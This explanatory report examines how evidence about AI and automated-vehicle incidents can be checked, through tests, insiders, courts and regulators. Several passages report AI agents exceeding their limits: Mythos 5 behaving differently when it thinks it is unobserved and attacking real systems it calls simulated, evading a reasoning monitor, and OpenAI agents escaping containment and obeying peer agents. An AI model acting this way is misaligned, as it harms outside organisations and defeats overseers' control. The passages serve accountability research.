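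The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. It may behave better to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Anthropic found signs of both in 2026. Mythos 5 was more candid when researchers told it that its answer was a private note its operators would not read. It admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of those answers, compared with 13% of its answers to ordinary questions.

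The company also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% figure could overstate the danger if the newer models would hold back on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had called the real internet a simulation, and a newer model could make the same mistake. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Its tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious.

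Others are sceptical of such tests too. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the benchmarks meant to measure their alignment. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said its assessment of AI companies had put little weight on benchmarks of models' tendencies or on artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. The assessment relied more on actual incidents, which at least avoid the question of whether a model would do the same outside a test.

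### METR's proposal for testing after an incident

In July 2026 METR proposed combining records of an incident with new experiments. According to The Decoder, the investigation would first establish how bad the behaviour was, including which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in training and determine whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause.

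Independent investigators would need unusually deep access. They would run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, using complete transcripts or the original environments. They would interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier examples. METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

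The Hugging Face inquiry was the narrower kind. It excluded both METR's questions about a wider pattern, worse behaviour and the role of training, and OpenAI's planned fixes.

Experiments were needed to explain why hundreds of agents accepted assignments from other agents on the message board. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain their obedience. An investigator with access to the model could have tested this by replaying the same messages as if they came from a stranger, and one with access to the training data could have trained a smaller model without the collaboration exercises. The agreement ruled out investigating this explanation.

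Anthropic has answered more of these questions about its own models. It found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that the internet was real. This reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common as training continued, and adding more alignment exercises reduced it. The company also replayed the incidents to test its safety monitors. A newer kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. These findings are fairly damaging for a company to publish about itself, but they still need an outside check. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks, which is much closer to what METR proposed than the six days it had at OpenAI.

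### What the model did and what it tends to do

Even a perfect repeat test could not show what happened on a particular day. Anthropic's unreleased research model, which had broken into an outside company's systems, recognised a real company's name and stopped. To see how typical this was, the researchers re-ran the model from that point, giving it up to ten further actions each time. It stopped in only 5.5% of the runs. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with an invented one, but always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real.

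Anthropic could not tell how long the model would otherwise have continued. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would more likely than not have stopped within about 130 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely.

The test therefore makes the model look much more worrying than the transcript does, and it is the better guide for predicting the model's behaviour. But an investigator who had only the reruns would have put the odds at about 17 to 1 that the model carried on with its attack, when the transcript shows that it stopped.

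## Employees and leaked documents

An employee may know whether a manager read a warning and chose to ignore it, which no log or repeat test can show. Employees may also know about incidents that left no trace outside the company. In September 2026, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an unnamed OpenAI staff member who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" there. Few outsiders could have known how true this was until OpenAI published its series of 19 cases, most of which predated the attack on Hugging Face.

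Blumenthal sensibly treated the remark as a lead. He asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and to say when its board's safety committee had learned of the breaches. The remark only had to be plausible, because a full answer would confirm or refute it.

Insiders usually report events more reliably than motives. Someone who attended a meeting can repeat what an executive said, but often has to guess why the executive said it.

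### Testing an insider's account

A journalist or regulator first asks how a source knows what they claim. An engineer who handled a security alert can describe it firsthand, while a colleague from the sales team may only have heard about it from others. Motive matters too, since a source may have a grudge, a job at a rival or strong views about AI risk, though none of these makes a claim false. Many employees also have a reason to withhold damaging facts, because they own shares in their company.

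The interviewer then checks whether the account is consistent and fits known dates, perhaps by asking about the same events again a week later. Small discrepancies are normal. Two accounts that match word for word are more suspicious, because the witnesses may have discussed what to say. A second source helps only if that person learned of the events independently.

Documents are often the best check on memory. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes e-mails in which two employees warned top executives months before the company's agents attacked other organisations. Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. People who know how events turned out tend to remember having predicted them. A dated e-mail proves that somebody sent a warning beforehand, but not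 that the warning described the weakness that later caused the trouble or that the executives understood it.

Leaked chat messages show what was written and when, but they have a similar weakness because whoever leaks them chooses where the excerpt starts and stops. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages about a dispute that began when an executive showed staff a draft blog post on 1 June. A careful reporter asks for the whole thread and for a second participant's copy.

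Readers can do almost none of this when the source is anonymous, so they have to judge the news outlet by its record. In July, Reuters's sources said that OpenAI had not noticed the Hugging Face attack for a week (cited in House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). OpenAI's own report later supported their account. According to Fortune, the report dates the start of the main part of the attack to 8 July and the internal alert to 19 July, so the sources had slightly understated the delay.

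### Who said what about the German wiki

The Reuters story of 4 September on the German wiki relied on public traces that outside researchers had found and on statements from "people familiar with the matter". Willison explains that this phrase means anonymous insiders whom the reporters and their editors find credible. They could be current or former employees, lawyers or contractors.

| Claim | Who made it | What later evidence supports |
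|---|---|---|
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | The researchers and two unnamed people | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| OpenAI knew before the story came out | Two unnamed people | Very likely: visitor logs and OpenAI's own wording support it |
| It kept quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach | The same two people | The silence is certain, but the reason rests on testimony |
| People inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation | Four unnamed people | Still testimony; OpenAI denies the part about its legal team |
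| Executives pressed employees to keep quiet | Nolan, describing the Reuters story | No support in the Reuters text of 4 September |

The last claim shows how a retelling can overstate testimony. Nolan wrote that unnamed employees had told Reuters of pressure from executives to stay silent, and that OpenAI had denied that its lawyers pressured them. The Reuters story was narrower. It did not call its sources employees, and it described resistance to widening an investigation. OpenAI's denial was also about the investigation: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Someone who read only Nolan's version would think that OpenAI had denied pressuring employees to stay silent, but Reuters's sources had not accused it of that, at least in that story.

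OpenAI's denial does not cover resistance from people outside the legal team. It also refers to "the incident", while the four sources said that some investigators wanted to examine a broader pattern of AI activity. The two accounts could both be true if, for example, a lawyer supported an inquiry into the wiki but advised against a search for similar cases.

The number of sources is also uncertain. The two people who said OpenAI had known may be among the four who described resistance, so there may be four to six sources. If all of them heard about the resistance from one frustrated investigator, they should count as roughly one source.

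The evidence that OpenAI knew is much better. In its statement of 5 September, the company wrote that it had "considered" the incident similar to cases of misalignment it had already made public. The past tense suggests that OpenAI had assessed the incident before the story appeared, and Engadget interpreted the statement as an admission that the company chose not to disclose it. OpenAI also gave a different reason for not disclosing it, saying that it had treated misalignment as a subject for research publications. The reason that the unnamed sources gave could also be true, since a company can have a policy and also find it convenient.

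The date of discovery is still unclear. The sources said that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", but *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* records the first visit from an OpenAI-related address on 21 June, almost eleven weeks before publication. Perhaps the sources were imprecise, or engineers knew in June and senior officials learned later. The date matters because people who knew in June could have acted before the Hugging Face attack. Rep. Greg Casar found that OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to its reply to Congress but declined to describe or count them. An employee who worked on those activities could say whether they included the wiki, and internal messages could show who had heard about it.

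### The price of talking

For years OpenAI's contracts discouraged such testimony. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within days, the company said it would drop the terms from its exit papers. It also released former employees from the promise, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

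That did not remove every restriction. In July 2024, according to The Washington Post, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to tell the company before speaking to regulators and to waive their right to government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures. Confidentiality agreements remain common in the industry, and many are reasonable because AI companies have real secrets to protect.

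A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell a leak from a safety warning. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the company alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which an attacker might find useful.

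The researchers deny wrongdoing. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes their statement that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's e-mail because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch and his co-authors campaign for whistleblowers, so they are hardly neutral, but the researchers' accounts are specific enough to check against OpenAI's personnel files and e-mail logs.

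CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a "thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't yet tell whether this is true. The researchers also warned that the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues know about the firings but can't see the evidence behind them.

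### Whom the law protects

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose work is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents; not contractors | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate |
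| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any job | A suspected violation of law | Government bodies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and of EU law in other listed fields | The employer or public authorities, including the AI Office; in some cases the public |
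| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, serious dangers to the public, and security weaknesses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the employer |

SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause for their belief, even if they turn out to be wrong. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But an employee who knew about the German wiki would have struggled to show that it met the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, and would have needed some other suspected breach of law to report.

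Neither Californian law protects disclosures to a reporter or an outside safety group. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, making this point about the three fired researchers. Bullock also thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, though he withheld judgement on whether the firings were right. His view is defensible for technical secrets, which a private group may be unable to keep safe, but it leaves a serious gap when the authorities do nothing. If the people who spoke to Reuters were employees in California, they probably had no whistleblower protection for doing so.

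The EU directive deals with this problem better. A person who has reported to an authority may go public if nobody takes appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. Anyone may go public at once if the public interest is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or achieve little. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted, anonymous reporting channel for people with a professional connection to a model's developer. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but if their Californian employer found out, they would find it hard to invoke the directive for protection.

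Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its agreements in August 2024, introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would bar companies from making workers sign away its protections, and would let a dismissed worker seek reinstatement and double back pay. Even so, it would not protect someone who went to the press first. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

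### Citizens who report on their own state

Arms-control scholars have proposed giving whole populations this role. In the 1950s, the American economist Seymour Melman and others suggested "inspection by the people", in which citizens would tell an international body about secret weapons work. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, later argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every state to give its citizens the legal right and duty to report such work. The main nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties contain no such duty.

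Mordechai Vanunu's disclosure shows how much one insider can reveal. He worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, which Israel said was for peaceful research. He secretly took about sixty photographs, some in an underground plant that separated plutonium, and brought them to The Sunday Times in London in 1986. The newspaper had published the forged Hitler diaries three years earlier and was careful this time. It had Frank Barnaby, a British nuclear physicist, question Vanunu at length, and showed the photographs to Theodore Taylor, a former American weapons designer.

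The photographs and Vanunu's technical knowledge were very strong evidence that Israel was producing plutonium for weapons. The newspaper's estimate of 100 to 200 warheads was less certain because it depended on Vanunu's production figures, equivalent to about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, and on how long the plant had run at that rate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the arsenal at about 90 warheads in 2025. Vanunu did not expose a broken treaty, because Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its government still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

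Before the story appeared on 5 October 1986, an Israeli agent had lured Vanunu to Rome, where other agents drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial. He served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the authorities barred him from leaving the country or speaking freely to foreigners, and jailed him again for breaking these restrictions.

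Israel is a democracy with a lively press, so an AI employee in an authoritarian state could expect at least as much danger. In Russia, the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed in 1992 that Moscow had developed a new class of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. The authorities jailed him and put him on trial, then dropped the case in 1994. But he spoke out during an unusually open period. In China, passing state secrets to foreigners can carry the death penalty, and a researcher who escaped might leave relatives behind.

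*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) nevertheless includes whistleblowers and interviews among the ways to verify a US-Chinese halt to dangerous AI development. Whistleblowers would help inspectors find hidden chips. Whistleblowers and interviews would both help them detect forbidden research, which may be hard to see from outside because it may need little equipment. An AI researcher could smuggle out better evidence than Vanunu's on a memory card, although a company's computers may record who copied the files. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the state had not sent the witness to mislead them, and they could seldom question the witness's colleagues freely. A treaty could let inspectors interview researchers abroad and bring their families out too. The UN Security Council gave inspectors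 in Iraq that power in 2002, but they interviewed nobody abroad before the war began.

Silence from employees is stronger evidence against cheating in an open society than in a closed one. Suppose a secret project has 500 employees, each with an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it. By the same formula as for sampling records, the chance of at least one report is about 92%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.01%, the figure falls to about 5%. An inspector who initially put the chance of cheating at 20% and heard nothing should lower that estimate to about 2% in the open society, but only to about 19% in the closed one.

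## Evidence obtained by courts, regulators and accident investigators

It is much harder for a company or its employees to refuse a court than to refuse a reporter. A preservation order forbids a party to delete records. A subpoena can require a party to hand over records or a witness to answer questions under oath. A search warrant lets police seize hardware. Penalties for concealment back up these powers. In the US, a judge can tell jurors to assume that evidence a party destroyed on purpose was unfavorable to that party, and knowingly giving federal investigators a false record can be a crime.

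Courts have already used some of these powers on AI companies. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new conversations lasted until late September. OpenAI complained that the order harmed its users' privacy, a fair point, since almost none of them were involved in the case.

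AI agents may leave unusually direct evidence. Lawyers usually have to infer from e-mails and calendars what somebody knew. But the law firm Steptoe points out that US discovery rules, which make each side in a lawsuit hand over relevant records, cover the notes that agents write to one another. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that an exploit was "outside intended scope", but that its peers were doing it and "We should continue." The note is good evidence of why the agent carried on, but it doesn't show that any employee knew about the exploit, and a lawsuit will often depend on whether one did.

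### The Uber crash, second by second

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's automated driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, can demand records and testimony. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software perceived.

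| Seconds before impact | What the software recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | A bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
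| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; the software holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The company had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. The software also would not brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't avoid.

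The car's radar first detected Herzberg from roughly 350 feet away, which left plenty of room to stop. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet.

Uber supplied the data and replayed the sensor readings at the investigators' request, but the investigators didn't have to rely on Uber's software alone. Video from inside the car showed that the operator had looked down towards her phone 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down six seconds before the impact and didn't look up until one second before it. Investigators also visited the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than in the car's video. Somebody who saw only the video might have concluded that no driver could have avoided Herzberg.

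The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that the board released over 400 pages before its final meeting, so outsiders could examine much more than the conclusion.

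A legal right to data doesn't guarantee the ability to read it. After another fatal crash that month, Fortune (2018) reported that the board needed Tesla's help to decode the car's recorded data, while also complaining that Tesla had published its own account of the crash. Companies that join an investigation must follow the board's instructions and may not announce their own conclusions about the cause. The board soon removed Tesla from the investigation but still needed the data.

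### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

When Cruise staff met regulators the next day, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that later investigated for Cruise. Staff played the full video but did not mention the dragging, expecting regulators to see it for themselves. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, and the video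 it showed reporters ended before the dragging began.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, heard about the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the longer footage, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the whole video at the first meeting. Either way, the two agencies discovered the omission in less than two weeks because they had compared what they knew.

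Quinn Emanuel, a law firm paid by Cruise, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. In January 2024, the firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had meant to mislead them. In November, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Companies sometimes accept such wording to avoid a trial. Still, Quinn Emanuel had excellent access and reached a conclusion more favourable to Cruise than the admission prosecutors obtained.

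Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and $112,500 to a California regulator. These penalties, mainly for what it had told the authorities rather than how its car had driven, were small for a company of its size. Losing the permits did it much more harm. The chief executive resigned within weeks of the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

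### The data Tesla could not find

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a stop sign at the end of a dark Florida road and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) follows the long search for a "snapshot", the detailed record of what Autopilot had detected.

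A police investigator obtained warrants and took the Autopilot computer, but only Tesla had the software to read it. A Tesla lawyer referred him to a technician at a service centre, who connected the computer to another car and told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had no training in forensic data recovery. Tesla gave the police one video and some logs. The investigator eventually closed the case, writing that the lawyer had provided "important evidence".

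The families sued, and Tesla's outside lawyers wrote that the data it had received did not include the snapshot. But the police had kept the computer, so the families subpoenaed it and obtained a court order requiring Tesla to cooperate. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who copied the contents directly from the chips without using Tesla's software. Tesla's representatives were present, and a former Secret Service cybersecurity expert checked the procedure and made an identical copy for each party.

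FlowingData (2025), quoting The Washington Post, reported that the hacker found the key data, marked for deletion, within minutes of opening his copy. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the data from the car. The American Bazaar reported that Tesla then acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers.

The technician had signed a declaration that he never received or powered up the computer on the day in question, but he contradicted it when lawyers questioned him under oath. Tesla's Autopilot manager testified that the company would have received either all the data or none. He said someone at Tesla had most likely deleted the data, probably in a large batch of files. Tesla said that it couldn't find the data and had not intentionally suppressed it. There is very strong evidence that Tesla received the snapshot, but much weaker evidence that anyone meant to delete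 this snapshot in particular.

The recovered data showed that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the end of the road and the parked car, but had given no forward collision warning. Other records showed that the driver was speeding, and Tesla argued that he had overridden the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025, the jury found a defect in the car and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to the driver. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026.

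Kushner also reports a case in which discovery cleared Tesla of a similar suspicion. Lawyers suing over a 2021 crash near Houston had alleged in court that the company had probably deleted Autopilot data, but later found that it hadn't.

How investigators handle a crashed Tesla's computer can decide the outcome of a case. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) quotes the engineer Philip Koopman, who advises people in serious Tesla crashes to make sure that nobody touches the computer. An accident investigator told Kushner that just powering up the Florida computer had begun to overwrite its data. The police could at least keep that computer, but an AI agent usually runs on servers that its developer owns or rents. If the developer deletes the records, the police may have no copy of their own.

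### Checking Waymo's safety claim

Compulsory reporting can produce evidence without a lawsuit. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes much of what they send. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses the same reports to support its safety claims. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) covers the company's latest comparison, in which Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

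To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo divides its reported injury crashes by the miles its cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. It estimates a human rate from police crash records and traffic data for the same areas, and adjusts it to match the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes do not appear in police records.

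If comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave Waymo with about 194. With numbers this large, chance could shift the result by only two or three percentage points. Removing the correction for unreported human crashes would matter more, lowering the human total to about 734 and Waymo's advantage to 74%. To erase that remaining advantage, Waymo would have to be hiding about 540 crashes, each with an injured person who might call the police or a lawyer.

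The claim that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries is therefore quite robust, although the exact percentage is less certain. The figures are much less informative about deaths, because human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance, at the US rate of a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles.

Waymo produces much of the evidence itself. It counts its own miles, which NHTSA does not require it to report, and its employees developed much of the method. But it publishes its list of crashes with NHTSA's report numbers, so anyone can check whether any are missing, and California collects mileage figures that allow a partial check. The journalist Timothy B. Lee read the descriptions of Waymo's most serious crashes and concluded that other drivers had caused most of them. This kind of check depends on what regulators publish, and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold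 the descriptions as confidential, as Tesla did for years.

The insurer Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, where it would have expected 26 from human drivers. Insurance claims are a useful separate source because injured people file them, but Waymo employees co-wrote the study.

Cars with a low crash rate can also drive dangerously. In 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. Nobody was hurt, so an injury comparison would not include any of these cases. Waymo recalled its software that December.

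### What ChatGPT's logs can prove

Chatbot users often have a copy of the most important record, the conversation itself. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

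A complete log can prove what Adam wrote, what ChatGPT answered and when. OpenAI's internal records could also show what the company's systems detected, which a transcript on a phone could not. According to Fortune (2025), the suit alleges that those systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. If the records confirm this, the family could show that OpenAI had a warning.

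The family and OpenAI rely on the same conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The family's account and OpenAI's count could both be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and later undermine that advice. A court needs the entire log because either side could select persuasive excerpts.

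Proving the cause of a death is harder because nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI says that Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had sought information elsewhere. Under California law, the family doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause, and it is generally enough to show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. But Adam's side of the log contains only what he chose to type, and rerunning the model can't show what he would have done without it.

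Courts sometimes use population studies when they face this problem with drugs or chemicals. If an exposure multiplies a risk by R, a simple estimate of the probability that it caused a particular exposed person's harm is

(R − 1) ÷ R

If an exposure raises the risk by half, the estimate is 33%, and if it triples the risk, the estimate is 67%. The estimate passes 50%, the usual standard in a civil case, only when the risk more than doubles. Nobody has reliably measured how much conversations like Adam's change the risk. This is hard to measure because people who are already suicidal may be more likely to have such conversations. Jurors will probably have to judge from the messages, his history and expert testimony.

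The case is still far from being decided. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge combined it with similar suits for shared pretrial work. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 in all. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen such suits, that the number could soon double, and that the litigation could last years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lead lawyers were appointed in August.

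A family's earlier suit against the chatbot company Character.AI also left the question of cause unresolved. A judge let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial.

A growing number of lawsuits is also weaker evidence than it appears. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but their complaints are not eight separate investigations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers had helped prepare.

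### Who could investigate an AI incident now

No authority has the NTSB's role for AI. Several have some of its powers.

| Authority | What it can compel | Main obstacle after an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, answers and access to a model | Its powers over unreleased models are unclear |
| FBI and federal prosecutors | Records, testimony and, with a warrant, hardware | Hacking laws generally require a person's intent; much of the evidence may stay secret |
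| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and sworn answers | It looks for unfair or deceptive business practices, not technical causes |
| US state attorneys general | Documents and testimony under state law | Few have technical staff |
| Australian police and privacy commissioner | Records and testimony; police can get search warrants | The developer's records are abroad |

The EU's AI Office has the powers best suited to verifying these claims. If a company's documents are not enough, the Office can examine a general-purpose model through its interface or source code, or appoint outside experts to do so. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act's provisions on these models don't include a power to search a company's offices.

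The Medicare breach shows how little evidence a victim's government may be able to obtain. The Australian government could test its own portal and publish its own correspondence, but neither gave Australians OpenAI's transcript of the agent's run. An agreement with the United States lets Australian police send some data orders directly to American technology companies, but they can't use it to target US persons, which include American corporations. To get the transcript, they would probably have to make a slower request through the US government.

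The US has many legal powers, but they are spread across agencies. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that existing agencies can already recall unsafe products or act against deceptive ones, including those that use AI. These agencies lack information and staff. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic received a $4 billion investment from Amazon alone.

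### A board for AI accidents

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes an independent agency that would look for the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. The proposal draws partly on the example of transport investigators. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies and witnesses to admit mistakes.

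One objection is that nobody may be held responsible for the harm. Streetsblog (2019) noted that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family and that prosecutors had not charged the company. The vehicle's operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Liability also gives someone a strong reason to keep looking for evidence. In the Tesla case, the police gave up, and the families' lawyers found the data years later.

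But liability gives the accused a reason to hide evidence, and a settlement can keep it hidden. Lawsuits also burden the people who bring them. OpenAI, for example, asked the Raines for footage of their son's memorial services and a list of the attendees.

The two approaches can work together. The Tempe investigation shows that a no-blame report can be scathing, and lawyers may still use the underlying evidence, but not the board's conclusions. The protection should not cover lying. Cruise's case suggests that a safety agency needs to be able to punish a false report even when it does not want to punish the original mistake.

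A board would also need secure independence and the power to compel evidence. The US Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate. It still produced a harsh report on Microsoft in 2024. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

Even a powerful board might be slow. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its Uber report, and the verdict in the Tesla case came more than six years after the crash. AI developers can replace several generations of models in that time, so an early order to preserve the model and its logs may matter more than an early finding. Courts can order disclosure quickly. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI over a man she said had stalked her with ChatGPT's encouragement. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged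 Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April, eight days after she sued.

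## Audits and document checks of safety commitments

An investigator checking whether a company kept a safety promise has to start from the promise's exact wording. AI companies publish many of these promises in frameworks, which describe how they will test models for dangerous abilities and what protections they will then use. Some promises are much easier to check than others.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) |
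|---|---|---|
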